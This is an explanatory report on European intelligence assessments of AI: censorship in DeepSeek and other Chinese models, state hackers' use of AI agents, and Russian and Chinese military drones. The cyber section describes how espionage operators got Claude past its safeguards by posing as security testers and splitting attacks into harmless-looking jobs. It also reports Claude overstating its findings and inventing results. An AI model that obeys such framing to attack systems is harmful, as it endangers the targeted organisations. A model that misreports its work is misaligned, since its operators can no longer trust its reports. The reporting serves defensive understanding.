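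Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report an even closer parallel to the Donbas answer in *R1dacted*. When they asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, its answer ended with "We firmly believe" and a prediction of reunification under the Communist Party. They found that R1 gives such answers even when people run it privately.

The Donbas answer recommends negotiations under the Minsk agreements, ceasefire deals from 2014 and 2015 that Russia abandoned in February 2022. A chatbot copying recent press conferences would be unlikely to suggest them, so older text is the more likely source. A chatbot with web search can copy from a government website, but EFIS doesn't show that DeepSeek did. Disconnecting the search would stop such copying, but it wouldn't remove language the model learned in training.

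### The app and the downloaded model

Running DeepSeek privately keeps users' questions from reaching the company, but may not remove the censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three non-Chinese models did not flag as harmful. In 97% of these cases, R1 gave a standard positive statement about China rather than refusing to answer.

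They then put the same questions to other DeepSeek models. V3, the company's general-purpose model, censored about 13% of them. Six smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output, censored 0.3% or less. EFIS doesn't name the version it means, which is a serious gap because all of these models carry DeepSeek's name, and one censored nearly a hundred times as many of these questions as another.

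In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), Arbabi and Kerschbaum got a different result for R1. They put 100 questions on China-sensitive subjects to eight models and measured how far each model's answers differed from the others', without deciding which answers were correct. R1's answers stood out when the model ran on DeepSeek's own service, but not when it ran on Amazon's servers.

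It is unclear how to reconcile this with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the censorship is in the weights. The difference may be partly due to the questions used. Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 had censored, while Arbabi and Kerschbaum averaged over all of theirs, so a few censored answers might not have changed the average much. A hosting company can also add its own instructions to a model, which could change its answers.

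DeepSeek's own service seems to have an additional filter. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports that four questions sent through the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". The message seems to come from a program that checks questions before they reach the model. Someone who downloads the weights wouldn't get that program, but would get whatever the model learned in training and tuning.

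Downloaded models may also reach more Europeans than the app does. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues that the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency paid for, tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models. None of the models was completely free of what the Chinese Communist Party calls "guidance" of public opinion, and developers who tried to remove it struggled. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often a user would notice the guidance. In the first half of 2025, Qwen models were the basis for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The licences often don't require a company to disclose which model it built on. A European could therefore use a Chinese model without knowing it, which EFIS doesn't discuss in its chapter.

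### What larger tests found

Academic studies strongly support EFIS's general claim that Chinese models leave things out. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four of them Chinese, in 100 separate conversations each. Asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time. The other Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, and the non-Chinese models 0% to 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology.

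Poor technology can't easily explain these results, because the gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions. The censorship also affected some harmless questions. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks have inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

Qiu and colleagues looked for omissions that a user wouldn't notice. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 subjects that Chinese censors had suppressed, and compared its written reasoning with its final answer. In 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the question but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with 20 subjects unrelated to China. The test is crude because an answer can discuss a subject without repeating its name. Only 12 questions, or 1.9%, produced an error or a blank reply.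 Pan and Xu's figure was much higher, at 36%, mainly because they also counted replies in which the model apologized or otherwise said it couldn't answer.

Both studies asked about China. The test closest to EFIS's is in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak research institute. The idea for it came from the Estonian chapter. The paper put the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Estonia, to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. Another AI model, Claude, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much unnecessary material about China it contained.

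On the ten most sensitive subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a substantial part of the answer with material about China in 35% of English answers and 75% of Mandarin ones. It did this when asked about human rights in Estonia, for example. Qwen did so only about 14% of the time in either language, so Chinese rules don't force every company to produce equally bad answers. Questions about food, geography and history mostly got normal answers, which fits the neutral replies EFIS got about 1991 and 2007. Whether a country was friendly or hostile to China made no difference.

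This is good support for EFIS's finding that DeepSeek inserts Chinese positions into answers about other countries, but the study asked each question only once per language, used an outside service that may alter the models' instructions, and relied on an AI to score the answers. The scores also measured only insertions, not omissions. None of these studies repeated EFIS's questions about Lu Shaye or the Estonian foreign ministry, so those findings still depend on EFIS's own account.

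Other research supports EFIS's observation that Chinese and English answers differ. Waight and colleagues found that American models are also more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, so Western chatbots are not a neutral standard, at least in Chinese. However, Pan and Xu compared both languages and found that a model's origin mattered more than the language used.

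The American government found much lower rates than CEIAS did. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 on one set of questions were only 5% in English and 12% in Chinese. The agency is hardly neutral, since the US commerce secretary used the same announcement to declare that American AI "dominates", so its low English figure for a Chinese model is more believable.

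At the other extreme, The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Chinese claims 60% of the time. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested the models on ten false claims from Chinese state-affiliated media. The results differ widely, largely because the researchers chose different questions and counted different things, so no single percentage can show how often DeepSeek will mislead an Estonian user.

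### Does Beijing intend this?

EFIS writes that its findings show that Beijing aims to instill a distorted world view in the West. DeepSeek's answers alone can't show this, because complying with Chinese domestic law could lead to the same answers.

Since 2023, Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". According to CEIAS, a company must submit a test of 2,000 questions before launch. The model has to refuse or give an acceptable answer to at least 90% of them, and may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. The easiest way to pass is probably to teach the model to recite the official position on sensitive subjects. The model would then do the same when somebody asks about human rights in Estonia, even if Chinese officials never intended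 the rules to affect such answers.

Pan and Xu found some evidence that the rules matter. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate in their study, came out before the rules took effect. They warn that this doesn't prove the rules caused the difference, because ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open.

Chinese officials and scholars cited by Colville and colleagues describe generative AI as a tool for "external propaganda" and for increasing China's influence over international debate. The government also encourages AI companies to expand abroad. EFIS is therefore probably right that Beijing welcomes DeepSeek's spread, but EFIS's own test doesn't show that anyone designed the answers for Western readers.

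### A threat that doesn't need a powerful model

EFIS is worried about what people read, so its argument depends little on how capable DeepSeek is. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the company's newer model about eight months behind the best American ones in the spring of 2026, but even a weaker model could leave out Lu Shaye's remarks just as well. Ability matters indirectly, because people are more likely to use a chatbot that is good and cheap.

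The size of the threat depends on how many people in Estonia use DeepSeek, whether they ask it about politics and whether they believe the answers. EFIS gives no figures for any of this. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), cites DeepSeek's claim of more than 600 million users, but many of them are presumably in China. Estonians can also read about Bucha in a newspaper or ask another chatbot. According to Pan and Xu, people who already know about a sensitive event often ask a Chinese chatbot about it only to test it, and learn little from a refusal. People who don't know about the event miss more information and are less likely to notice that it is missing.

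In this chapter, EFIS doesn't tell readers to stop using DeepSeek or ask for a ban. Sarah Cook, a researcher writing for CEPA, argues for rules requiring companies to disclose which model their products are built on. Disclosure would help people who use a Chinese model without knowing it, but not those who open DeepSeek's own app and trust what it tells them about Estonia.

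## What do the reports say about AI in state cyberattacks and espionage?

Hackers use language models to write computer code. The intelligence services say AI makes state hackers faster and lets fewer people attack more targets. The services describe almost no cases, but AI developers have published several since late 2025, and these strongly support the claims about speed and scale. The evidence that AI turns beginners into dangerous attackers is weaker. The boldest Dutch judgement is that China has probably caught up with the United States in offensive cyber capability, but Dutch military intelligence (MIVD) doesn't attribute that to AI.

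### Where AI saves a hacker time

Attackers first find out which of a target's computers they can reach from the internet. They get in by tricking an employee, using a stolen password or exploiting a vulnerability, which is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the software's maker never intended. Then they look for interesting material, copy it and try to keep their access for later.

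AI can help with all of this. A model can collect public information about a ministry's staff and write a believable message to one of them in a language the attacker doesn't speak. It can search programs for mistakes, write code and fix it when it fails. It can also sort thousands of stolen documents, which used to take many analysts who could read them.

AI agents save hackers even more time than chatbots, whose suggestions a hacker still has to carry out. In an agent, the language model operates other software and uses the results to choose the next step, so a hacker can leave a dozen agents working on a dozen targets overnight.

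### What the services claim

The AIVD's broadest claim, in a chapter on technology, is that generative AI lets people with limited technical knowledge automate a growing share of cyberattacks, and so carry them out faster and on a larger scale. It doesn't say that any beginner has done this, or how large the share is. In its chapter on cyber threats, it adds that AI considerably speeds up the development of new ways to attack.

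The Dutch services are more specific about Russia. The AIVD and the MIVD both write that Russia's capacity for cyberattacks is growing and that Russian hackers can work at a high tempo, partly because they can automate some of their attacks, including with AI. This claim is quite modest, because automation is only one reason for the tempo and AI is only one kind of automation. Hackers had simpler kinds long before chatbots, such as programs that try the same password on a thousand accounts. The MIVD also notes that the number of Russian hacking groups is rising, which would lead to more attacks even without AI.

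PST expects state hackers to attack Norwegian organisations in 2026 in operations where AI plays "a key role". It writes that hackers can use AI at all stages of a break-in, which reduces the need for human operators. It will be hard to tell whether the forecast was right, because PST doesn't define "a key role" and victims rarely learn how an attacker wrote a message or a piece of code.

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (EFIS) writes that "numerous reports" describe AI in use at every stage of a cyberattack, from planning to execution. It doesn't name the reports or say that it has seen this itself. The claim appears in a chapter of advice on protecting classified information, which lists AI risks of all kinds. EFIS also states there that AI-generated fake news influenced election campaigns in Moldova and Ireland by causing panic over invented events. However, it doesn't mention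 AI in its much longer account of the Moldovan election.

Säpo's remark that AI strengthens those who wish to harm Sweden is even more general. The German report has no heading about Russian or Chinese hackers who use AI.

AI isn't the main change that the Dutch services report since 2024. The AIVD noted in 2024 that more countries were setting up offensive cyber programmes. In 2025 it found these programmes more dangerous than it had thought, while the threat from Russia and China remained as high as before. It also saw more attacks on mobile phones and more incidents involving zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. The MIVD described a reorganisation as the new development in China.

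### Has China caught up because of AI?

According to the MIVD, the Chinese army reorganised its cyber units in 2024 and pooled their technical capabilities. In 2025 this allowed Chinese hackers to keep changing their tools and to respond very flexibly to opportunities. The MIVD thinks China can now combine cyberattacks with military operations more effectively, and concludes that China probably equals the United States in offensive cyber capability. It doesn't mention AI in this passage.

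The MIVD also describes a large and varied network of Chinese companies and research institutes that supply state hackers with specialist knowledge of Western hardware and software. In 2025 it found that several parts of one army unit were competing to find vulnerabilities in the same type of network device. PST says that Chinese law requires researchers to report any vulnerability they find to the authorities within two days. It also says that private contractors have greatly increased the capacity of the Chinese services, and that some of them break into systems on their own initiative and try to sell the access.

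People and a steady supply of vulnerabilities can explain much of the success of state hackers without AI. According to the AIVD, Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that broke into telecoms companies, operated unnoticed for almost two years. The AIVD doesn't mention AI in that case either.

The MIVD doesn't explain how it compared China with the United States. American cyber capabilities are mostly secret, and the MIVD believes that only a limited share of Chinese operations against Dutch interests is detected, so outsiders can do little to test the comparison.

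AI would also be an unlikely explanation for China catching up, because Chinese hackers often use American models, which American agencies can use too. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises findings by Google's threat researchers, who saw one Chinese espionage group switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex, all American products, to write attack code and deceptive emails. AI may still make Chinese hackers more dangerous to a Dutch company, because that danger depends on how good they are, not on how they compare with the Americans. Feike Hacquebord, a researcher at the security company TrendAI, says in LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* that state hackers don't need to own the most advanced models as long as they have access to them.

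### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, for espionage. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

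The operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for a security company testing a client's defences, and they divided the attack into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate. Several copies of Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Claude also kept records so that another operator could take over. The group used mostly ordinary, freely available security tools, which it connected to Claude with its own software.

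People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting systems to breaking into them, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. If each hour of Claude's work needs ten minutes of attention, one operator can supervise six such jobs at once.

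Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. The estimate doesn't account for how important each task was. A person who spends a few minutes deciding which ministry to attack may contribute more than an agent that spends hours listing its computers. The estimate also doesn't measure how often the attacks succeeded, and most of the roughly 30 targets apparently kept the attackers out.

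Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, so Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders couldn't verify the attribution or the percentages, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical traces that other security companies could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the account, since it sells AI to security teams and its report urges them to use more of it. But the account could also hurt its reputation, because Anthropic was admitting that spies had tricked its product into attacking governments.

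Later publications add less confirmation than they seem to. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, calls the campaign "a qualitative change", but its footnote leads back to Anthropic's report. *FragBench* (2026), a paper on attacks that hackers disguise by splitting them into harmless-looking pieces, lists many reported incidents and rates the evidence for each. It accepts the Anthropic case, but notes that in some others a security company only inferred the use of AI, for example from the style of a fake website. Some of EFIS's "numerous reports" may repeat the same few cases.

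### What the 2026 cases add

Better support came in September 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes technical traces for some cases. One case closely matches the Dutch claim about Russian hackers. A group whose methods and targets resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, used AI in every part of its work against more than 20 organisations. Most were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and they included ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make military drones or drone parts.

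The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malicious software and, if one did, rewrote the software until it went undetected again. Normally, once defenders learn to recognise a hacker's tool, the hacker needs days or weeks to build another. Here the hackers needed much less effort, and mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from North Africa.

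This shows that a Russian group could work faster by automating with AI, as the AIVD and MIVD said. But it happened mostly after the year the Dutch reports cover, so it can't show what the two services knew when they wrote them.

The other large espionage case in the same publication involves Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. Two of the operators were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. Their AI agents searched for vulnerabilities around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network devices in one month. Another thirteen agents collected public military and government material on a schedule.

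Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't say that a Chinese agency ordered it. The group attacked many Chinese organisations and concentrated its hands-on work on them, which is strange for a foreign intelligence operation. This looks more like the work of the private Chinese hacking market that PST and the MIVD describe, where a break-in can be an assignment, a business venture or practice for a job interview, and it can be unclear which. AI could enlarge this market considerably, because small teams can now search for vulnerabilities that they might later sell to the state.

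Google's evidence changed quickly over the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive at reconnaissance, deception and writing malicious software. Google later found what it believed was the first zero-day attack developed with AI, according to CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns*. The attackers had planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the flaw may have stopped them.

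Help Net Security reported that, as of September, Google's researchers had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but two months later they had. Its article *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server on which several AI models compared popular web programs before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it. One of the files contained comments in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Nothing in the article connects the operator to the Russian state.

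Anthropic and Google, in reports published a year apart, each describe a different kind of "first". In the 2025 campaign Anthropic describes, people approved the important steps, while in Google's November case no person was involved between the update and the attack. For state hackers, PST's statement that AI reduces the need for human operators still seems about right. LBC reports TrendAI's conclusion that people continue to direct Russian hacking campaigns, and Help Net Security says that suspected Chinese espionage groups are experimenting with ready-made attack agents. These agents are fast but noisy, and they leave traces that make them easier to catch, so they may not yet suit spies who hope to stay in a telecoms network for two years.

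The MIVD also expected more campaigns in 2026 that exploit vulnerabilities, particularly in routers, firewalls and similar devices. Google counted 22 zero-day attacks in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Help Net Security. One month is a small sample, and the count doesn't separate states from criminals or show how many of the attackers used AI, but the MIVD seems to have been right to expect an increase.

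### Can beginners now do it?

The FBI agrees with the AIVD's claim about limited technical knowledge. On 13 November 2026 it issued a warning about ARTEX, a free program that uses language models to automate several stages of a break-in. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes the warning as saying that the program lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once. Hackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies and others.

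Anthropic likewise writes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its best example is a single French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist used the AI for free with access keys stolen from other customers, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. The records included people's political opinions. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, so weaker models were enough for these attacks.

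But the activist also built a tool to find the stolen keys and used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. Claude helped develop and test that attack, so it is hard to tell how much the activist knew beforehand. Someone who can direct such work is probably not a beginner, and the Changsha students were studying computing. These cases are stronger evidence that one skilled person can now do the work of a team than that an unskilled person can do the work of a skilled one.

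Made-up results are a bigger problem for beginners, who can't recognise them. Help Net Security reports that in October 2026, after fixes were released for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared online that didn't work. Defenders lost time because they had to check each one, and presumably so did attackers who tried to use them.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts that misused its models. About 67% used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in, which usually takes more judgement. As the firm warns, Anthropic sees only misuse of its own products, so the figures probably describe careless attackers better than the Russian and Chinese services.

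### Recruiting and deceiving people

Intelligence services still need human sources. PST expects Russia to make more attempts to recruit sources online in 2026. Chinese services increasingly ask their sources to recruit others, for instance by advertising part-time jobs or writing to people on LinkedIn. The supposed employer may be a think tank or consultancy, and it first pays for non-public information that sounds harmless. People who answer these advertisements often don't know they are working for Chinese intelligence.

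PST doesn't mention AI in this part of its report, but it does under cyber operations, where it sees considerable potential for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. Posing as a consultant on LinkedIn is a similar kind of manipulation, and AI can supply the face, career history and fluent Norwegian it requires. The Dutch services describe hackers who stayed in contact with a victim for months before a decisive phone call. A language model could keep up many such conversations at once, but the AIVD doesn't say that anyone used one. In other cases, hackers took over Signal and WhatsApp accounts by posing as the app's support staff or chatbot and asking for a code, which a person can do without AI, using a few prepared sentences.

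North Korea provides the best evidence that AI-made identities work. PST writes that North Korean programmers used forged papers to get remote jobs at Norwegian and other Western companies. According to LBC, TrendAI's report describes such applicants changing their faces on camera, sending CVs written by AI and reading out a chatbot's answers during technical interviews. If these methods convince an employer in a live interview, a Russian or Chinese recruiter could probably use them to convince a lonely engineer, though none of the services describes a case of this.

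AI is less useful once the relationship with a source depends on pressure. PST is worried that Russia will recruit among the roughly 100,000 Ukrainian refugees in Norway by threatening their relatives or property in occupied areas. Such threats work because Russia controls the territory. Some sources don't need persuading. In 2024 PST arrested a Norwegian who had offered information to Russia and Iran. A court convicted him in 2025, and he has appealed.

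### AI for defenders, and the basics

The AIVD says generative AI can automate a growing share of cyber defence, and it says almost the same about attacks. For example, Google uses one AI agent to find vulnerabilities and another to repair them, and Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage campaign. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders can examine their own code before anyone attacks it, but a repair protects only those who install it. The AIVD also calls the contest unequal because state hackers don't work under the same legal limits as Dutch organisations.

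It also warns against fixating on complex threats. Its report quotes the Dutch national coordinator for counterterrorism and security, who found that many digital incidents happen because organisations neglect basic "digital hygiene", so the average organisation should start with simple measures such as installing updates. The cases from 2026 mostly support this advice. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers found attackers with AI still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

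AI makes basic security more urgent. If an agent can turn a security update into an attack within hours, as ETV Bharat reports, an organisation that installs updates once a month is exposed for weeks. Basic security can't fully protect against zero-days, which are unknown flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. In the summer of 2025, attackers used such flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that lets employees work from home, and the Dutch public prosecution service was among their victims. The coordinator's advice is for an average organisation, and a ministry or a drone manufacturer that supplies Ukraine needs to do much more.

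## What do the reports say about Russian and Chinese military AI?

The intelligence services write a great deal about Russian drones but hardly anything about AI inside them. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says drones account for up to 70% of the weapons and equipment lost in the war, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (EFIS). That gave Russian hackers good reason to target companies that make drones. Several services name AI as a priority for China's military but don't describe a programme, a budget or a system that soldiers use.

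Readers can easily confuse "unmanned", "autonomous" and "AI". A drone that a soldier steers, a drone that steers itself into a tank and a program that helps a general choose targets work quite differently, and a defence that stops one may be useless against another.

### Piloted drones, self-guiding drones and headquarters software

An FPV ("first person view") drone sends live video to an operator, who wears goggles and steers it by radio into the target. It doesn't need AI. Its weak point is the radio link, because a jammer can drown out the signal, and even without jamming the picture often breaks up in the last seconds, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Both armies in Ukraine have partly solved this by replacing the radio link with a thin optical fibre that the drone unwinds behind it, so a drone that resists jamming may contain no AI.

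Long-range attack drones such as Russia's Geran-2 usually have no pilot. They mostly follow a route programmed before take-off, according to the Norwegian Intelligence Service (NIS). Such a drone makes no decisions itself. It uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to reach a set of coordinates and explodes there regardless of what is at that location.

A self-guiding drone carries a small computer that analyses the picture from its camera. In the simplest version, the operator marks a tank on the screen, and the software tracks that part of the picture and steers towards it even if the radio link fails. Some guided missiles did this long before modern AI. A more capable drone uses a neural network trained on thousands of pictures of tanks, so it can find one without help. Similar software can navigate by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images when someone jams satellite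 navigation. The most autonomous drones search an area and attack any target they recognise without human approval. Decoys, snowfall and farm tractors can fool all of these systems.

AI that supports command and targeting runs on computers at headquarters. It takes in drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted calls and soldiers' reports, marks possible targets, checks whether two reports concern the same gun, and suggests which unit could hit each target. A language model can also summarise the reports and draft a plan. An officer still makes the decision, but one with a long list of targets and two minutes for each may approve nearly all of them. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a memo for the Danish armed forces and politicians, describes a shift from AI in individual weapons to connected systems that support planning and the choice of targets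 at every level of command. It cites signs of this shift in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. The signs from Ukraine may not be evidence about Russia, because the Ukrainian army has this kind of software too.

The main statements in the annual reports concern these technologies as follows:

| Service | State | What the service writes | Technology | How specific is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFIS | Russia | The army is setting up about 190 battalions for unmanned systems | Drones, with no mention of AI | Names units and places |
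| NIS | Russia | More than 5,000 attack drones a month since the summer of 2025 | Drones, with no mention of AI | Gives numbers |
| MIVD | Russia | One-way attack drones combine simplicity and ingenuity | Drones, with no mention of AI | General |
| MIVD | China | AI is one of several military "trump cards" | Not stated | Names a priority only |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service | China | AI could be useful in drone warfare | Probably self-guiding or cooperating drones | Names a possibility only |
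| Danish Defence Intelligence Service | China | Civilian universities work with the military on AI | Research | Names institutions but no project |
| EFIS | Both | The two countries cooperate on AI and robotics | Research | Names fields but no project |

### Russia is building a mass army of drones

EFIS gives the most detailed account of how Russia is organising its drones. Putin ordered a separate branch for unmanned systems in the autumn of 2025, almost certainly to bring the many units improvised during the war under one command and teach them the same tactics. Most of the planned battalions will fly drones for the ground forces, the airborne forces and the naval infantry. The navy is setting up units with unmanned attack boats in every fleet. Ground robots are less advanced, and mostly carry supplies, lay or clear mines and scout dangerous terrain.

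Some of the new units are close to Estonia. The Baltic Fleet has formed a regiment of unmanned naval strike craft, and the Leningrad Military District has a drone regiment, although both still need people and equipment. EFIS tells NATO countries to prepare for an enemy that uses large numbers of drones on land, at sea and in the air, across all of Estonia at once.

EFIS doesn't mention AI in this chapter. It describes Russia's drones as simple and mass-produced, and worries about their number. A national project aims to train a million drone specialists and bring drone courses to 75% of Russian schools by 2030. This suggests that Russia doesn't expect its drones to fly themselves soon, but the evidence is weak because the specialists could include engineers, mechanics or programmers who work on autonomous flight.

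Production figures from the Danish Defence Intelligence Service also suggest that people still fly most Russian drones. Russia made at least 50,000 short-range drones in 2023 and at least 2 million in 2025, while its production of drones with a range of more than 50 kilometres rose from at least 5,000 to at least 35,000. On these figures, Russia made more than fifty short-range drones for every long-range one in 2025, and the short-range group includes the FPV drones that need a pilot.

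These numbers also show why Russia would want AI. A good FPV pilot takes time to train, can fly only one drone at a time and is a valuable target. If software handled the last few hundred metres of flight, a less experienced pilot could hit a moving vehicle, and a jammer near the target would be much less useful. A cheap improvement would matter a great deal if Russia could add it to even a tenth of two million drones.

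The Dutch military intelligence service, MIVD, comes a little closer to discussing military AI. It writes that Russia is investing mainly in unmanned systems and weapons against them, and that combat experience has made Russian forces considerably better, particularly with drones. During Zapad-2025, a large exercise with Belarus, Russia practised using unmanned systems at all levels. MIVD also sees "ingenuity" in Russia's one-way attack drones. This might include machine vision, but MIVD doesn't say so, and the word could equally refer to a better engine or a cheap decoy that draws fire.

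NIS expects Russia to give its weapons more range, more precision and a better chance of getting past jamming and other countermeasures, and says attack drones are a high priority. Machine vision is one way to achieve this, and a better navigation antenna is another. NIS mentions drone antennas as a possible use for civilian navigation equipment. It lists jamming, weather, faulty programming and technical errors as reasons Russian drones might stray into NATO airspace. These are mostly problems that a drone following instructions would have, and NIS doesn't mention a drone picking the wrong target by itself.

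Leaving out AI makes sense in explaining what is killing Ukrainian soldiers now, but it's a more serious gap for readers who use the reports to plan a defence. EFIS says NATO needs a breakthrough in countering drones, and a company or ministry might conclude that it should buy jammers. Jammers work against drones that depend on radio or satellite signals, but they do little against drones that recognise their targets with their own cameras. Defenders have to shoot those down, catch them in nets or deceive them.

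### What Ukrainians found in the wreckage

Evidence of AI in Russian drones comes mainly from people who take them apart. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. The drone contained a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer with a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that must process camera images quickly. Ukrainian officers also reported finding a Jetson module and a thermal camera in the MS001, a modified Shahed-type drone.

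These parts strongly suggest that Russia is trying to build self-guiding drones, since a drone that only relays video or flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need such a powerful computer. They don't show how well the software works. To find out, an investigator would have to recover the program, run it on new pictures and count how often it makes errors such as mistaking a bus for an armoured vehicle. A handful of captured drones is also too few to show how many of the two million have such a computer.

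Ukraine also has an interest in publicising foreign parts, because it wants Western governments to enforce their sanctions. This is more of a reason to be careful with its claims about performance than to doubt its list of parts, which other governments and the manufacturers can check against photographs and serial numbers.

The V2U became public seven months before NIS finished editing its report. NIS and EFIS almost certainly knew about it, so they probably left it out because they considered it a minor part of the drone war in 2025. They may well have been right at the time, but an annual report that describes only the most common weapon will tend to be late in describing the one that replaces it.

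### Can Russia's headquarters use AI?

The services write even less about AI in Russian military command. Their reports suggest that Russia has plenty of information for such software to use in some areas but too little in others.

Russian forces use hacked information in their military operations in Ukraine, according to MIVD, including data on Ukrainian troop movements and the locations of individual soldiers. AI is well suited to sorting such data quickly, but MIVD doesn't say that Russia uses it for this. Russian hackers do use AI agents elsewhere, as the 2026 espionage cases showed.

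Russia has much more trouble seeing what happens far behind the front. MIVD writes that Russia has too few reconnaissance satellites of its own and therefore can't fully keep up the tempo that modern war requires. Command posts and supply depots are hard to find without such satellites. Russia tries to make up for the shortage with public satellite images, satellites and images from Chinese companies, and reconnaissance drones. AI could help Russian officers analyze the images faster, but it can't replace images they don't have.

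Command also involves more than finding targets. NIS observes that Russia has been unable to concentrate and coordinate its forces or exploit its small breakthroughs. If Russian headquarters have good AI for planning, it hasn't solved this problem. A lack of software probably isn't the main cause, because surveillance drones on both sides make it very hard to gather troops for a large attack without being seen, even if a program recommends one.

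### China's "trump cards"

In the best-known sentence about Chinese military AI in this year's reports, MIVD writes that China gives priority to developing military "trump cards" such as quantum technology, artificial intelligence and biotechnology. The sentence doesn't cover what the Chinese army does with AI, which part of the army is in charge, how much it spends or whether any unit has received a system.

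In the same passage, MIVD gives much better examples for technologies that get less attention than AI. New materials might greatly reduce the drag on Chinese submarines, making them more efficient and harder to detect, and 3D printers could make spare parts just behind the front line. Both examples are specific enough for an engineer to judge whether they are plausible. For AI, MIVD offers only the metaphor of a trump card, which suggests a decisive advantage.

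The Danish Defence Intelligence Service names the same three fields and adds that progress in them would give China military advantages. It says AI could be useful in drone warfare, for example. These are general points that would apply equally to Denmark. The service is more concrete about quantum technology. In more than a page, it explains how a quantum computer would break encryption, why China is probably already storing encrypted messages to read later, and that China could have such a computer within 10 to 15 years. Armies were already using AI in 2025, so there was more to explain about it than about a computer that doesn't exist yet, though the service may have thought readers needed less help with AI.

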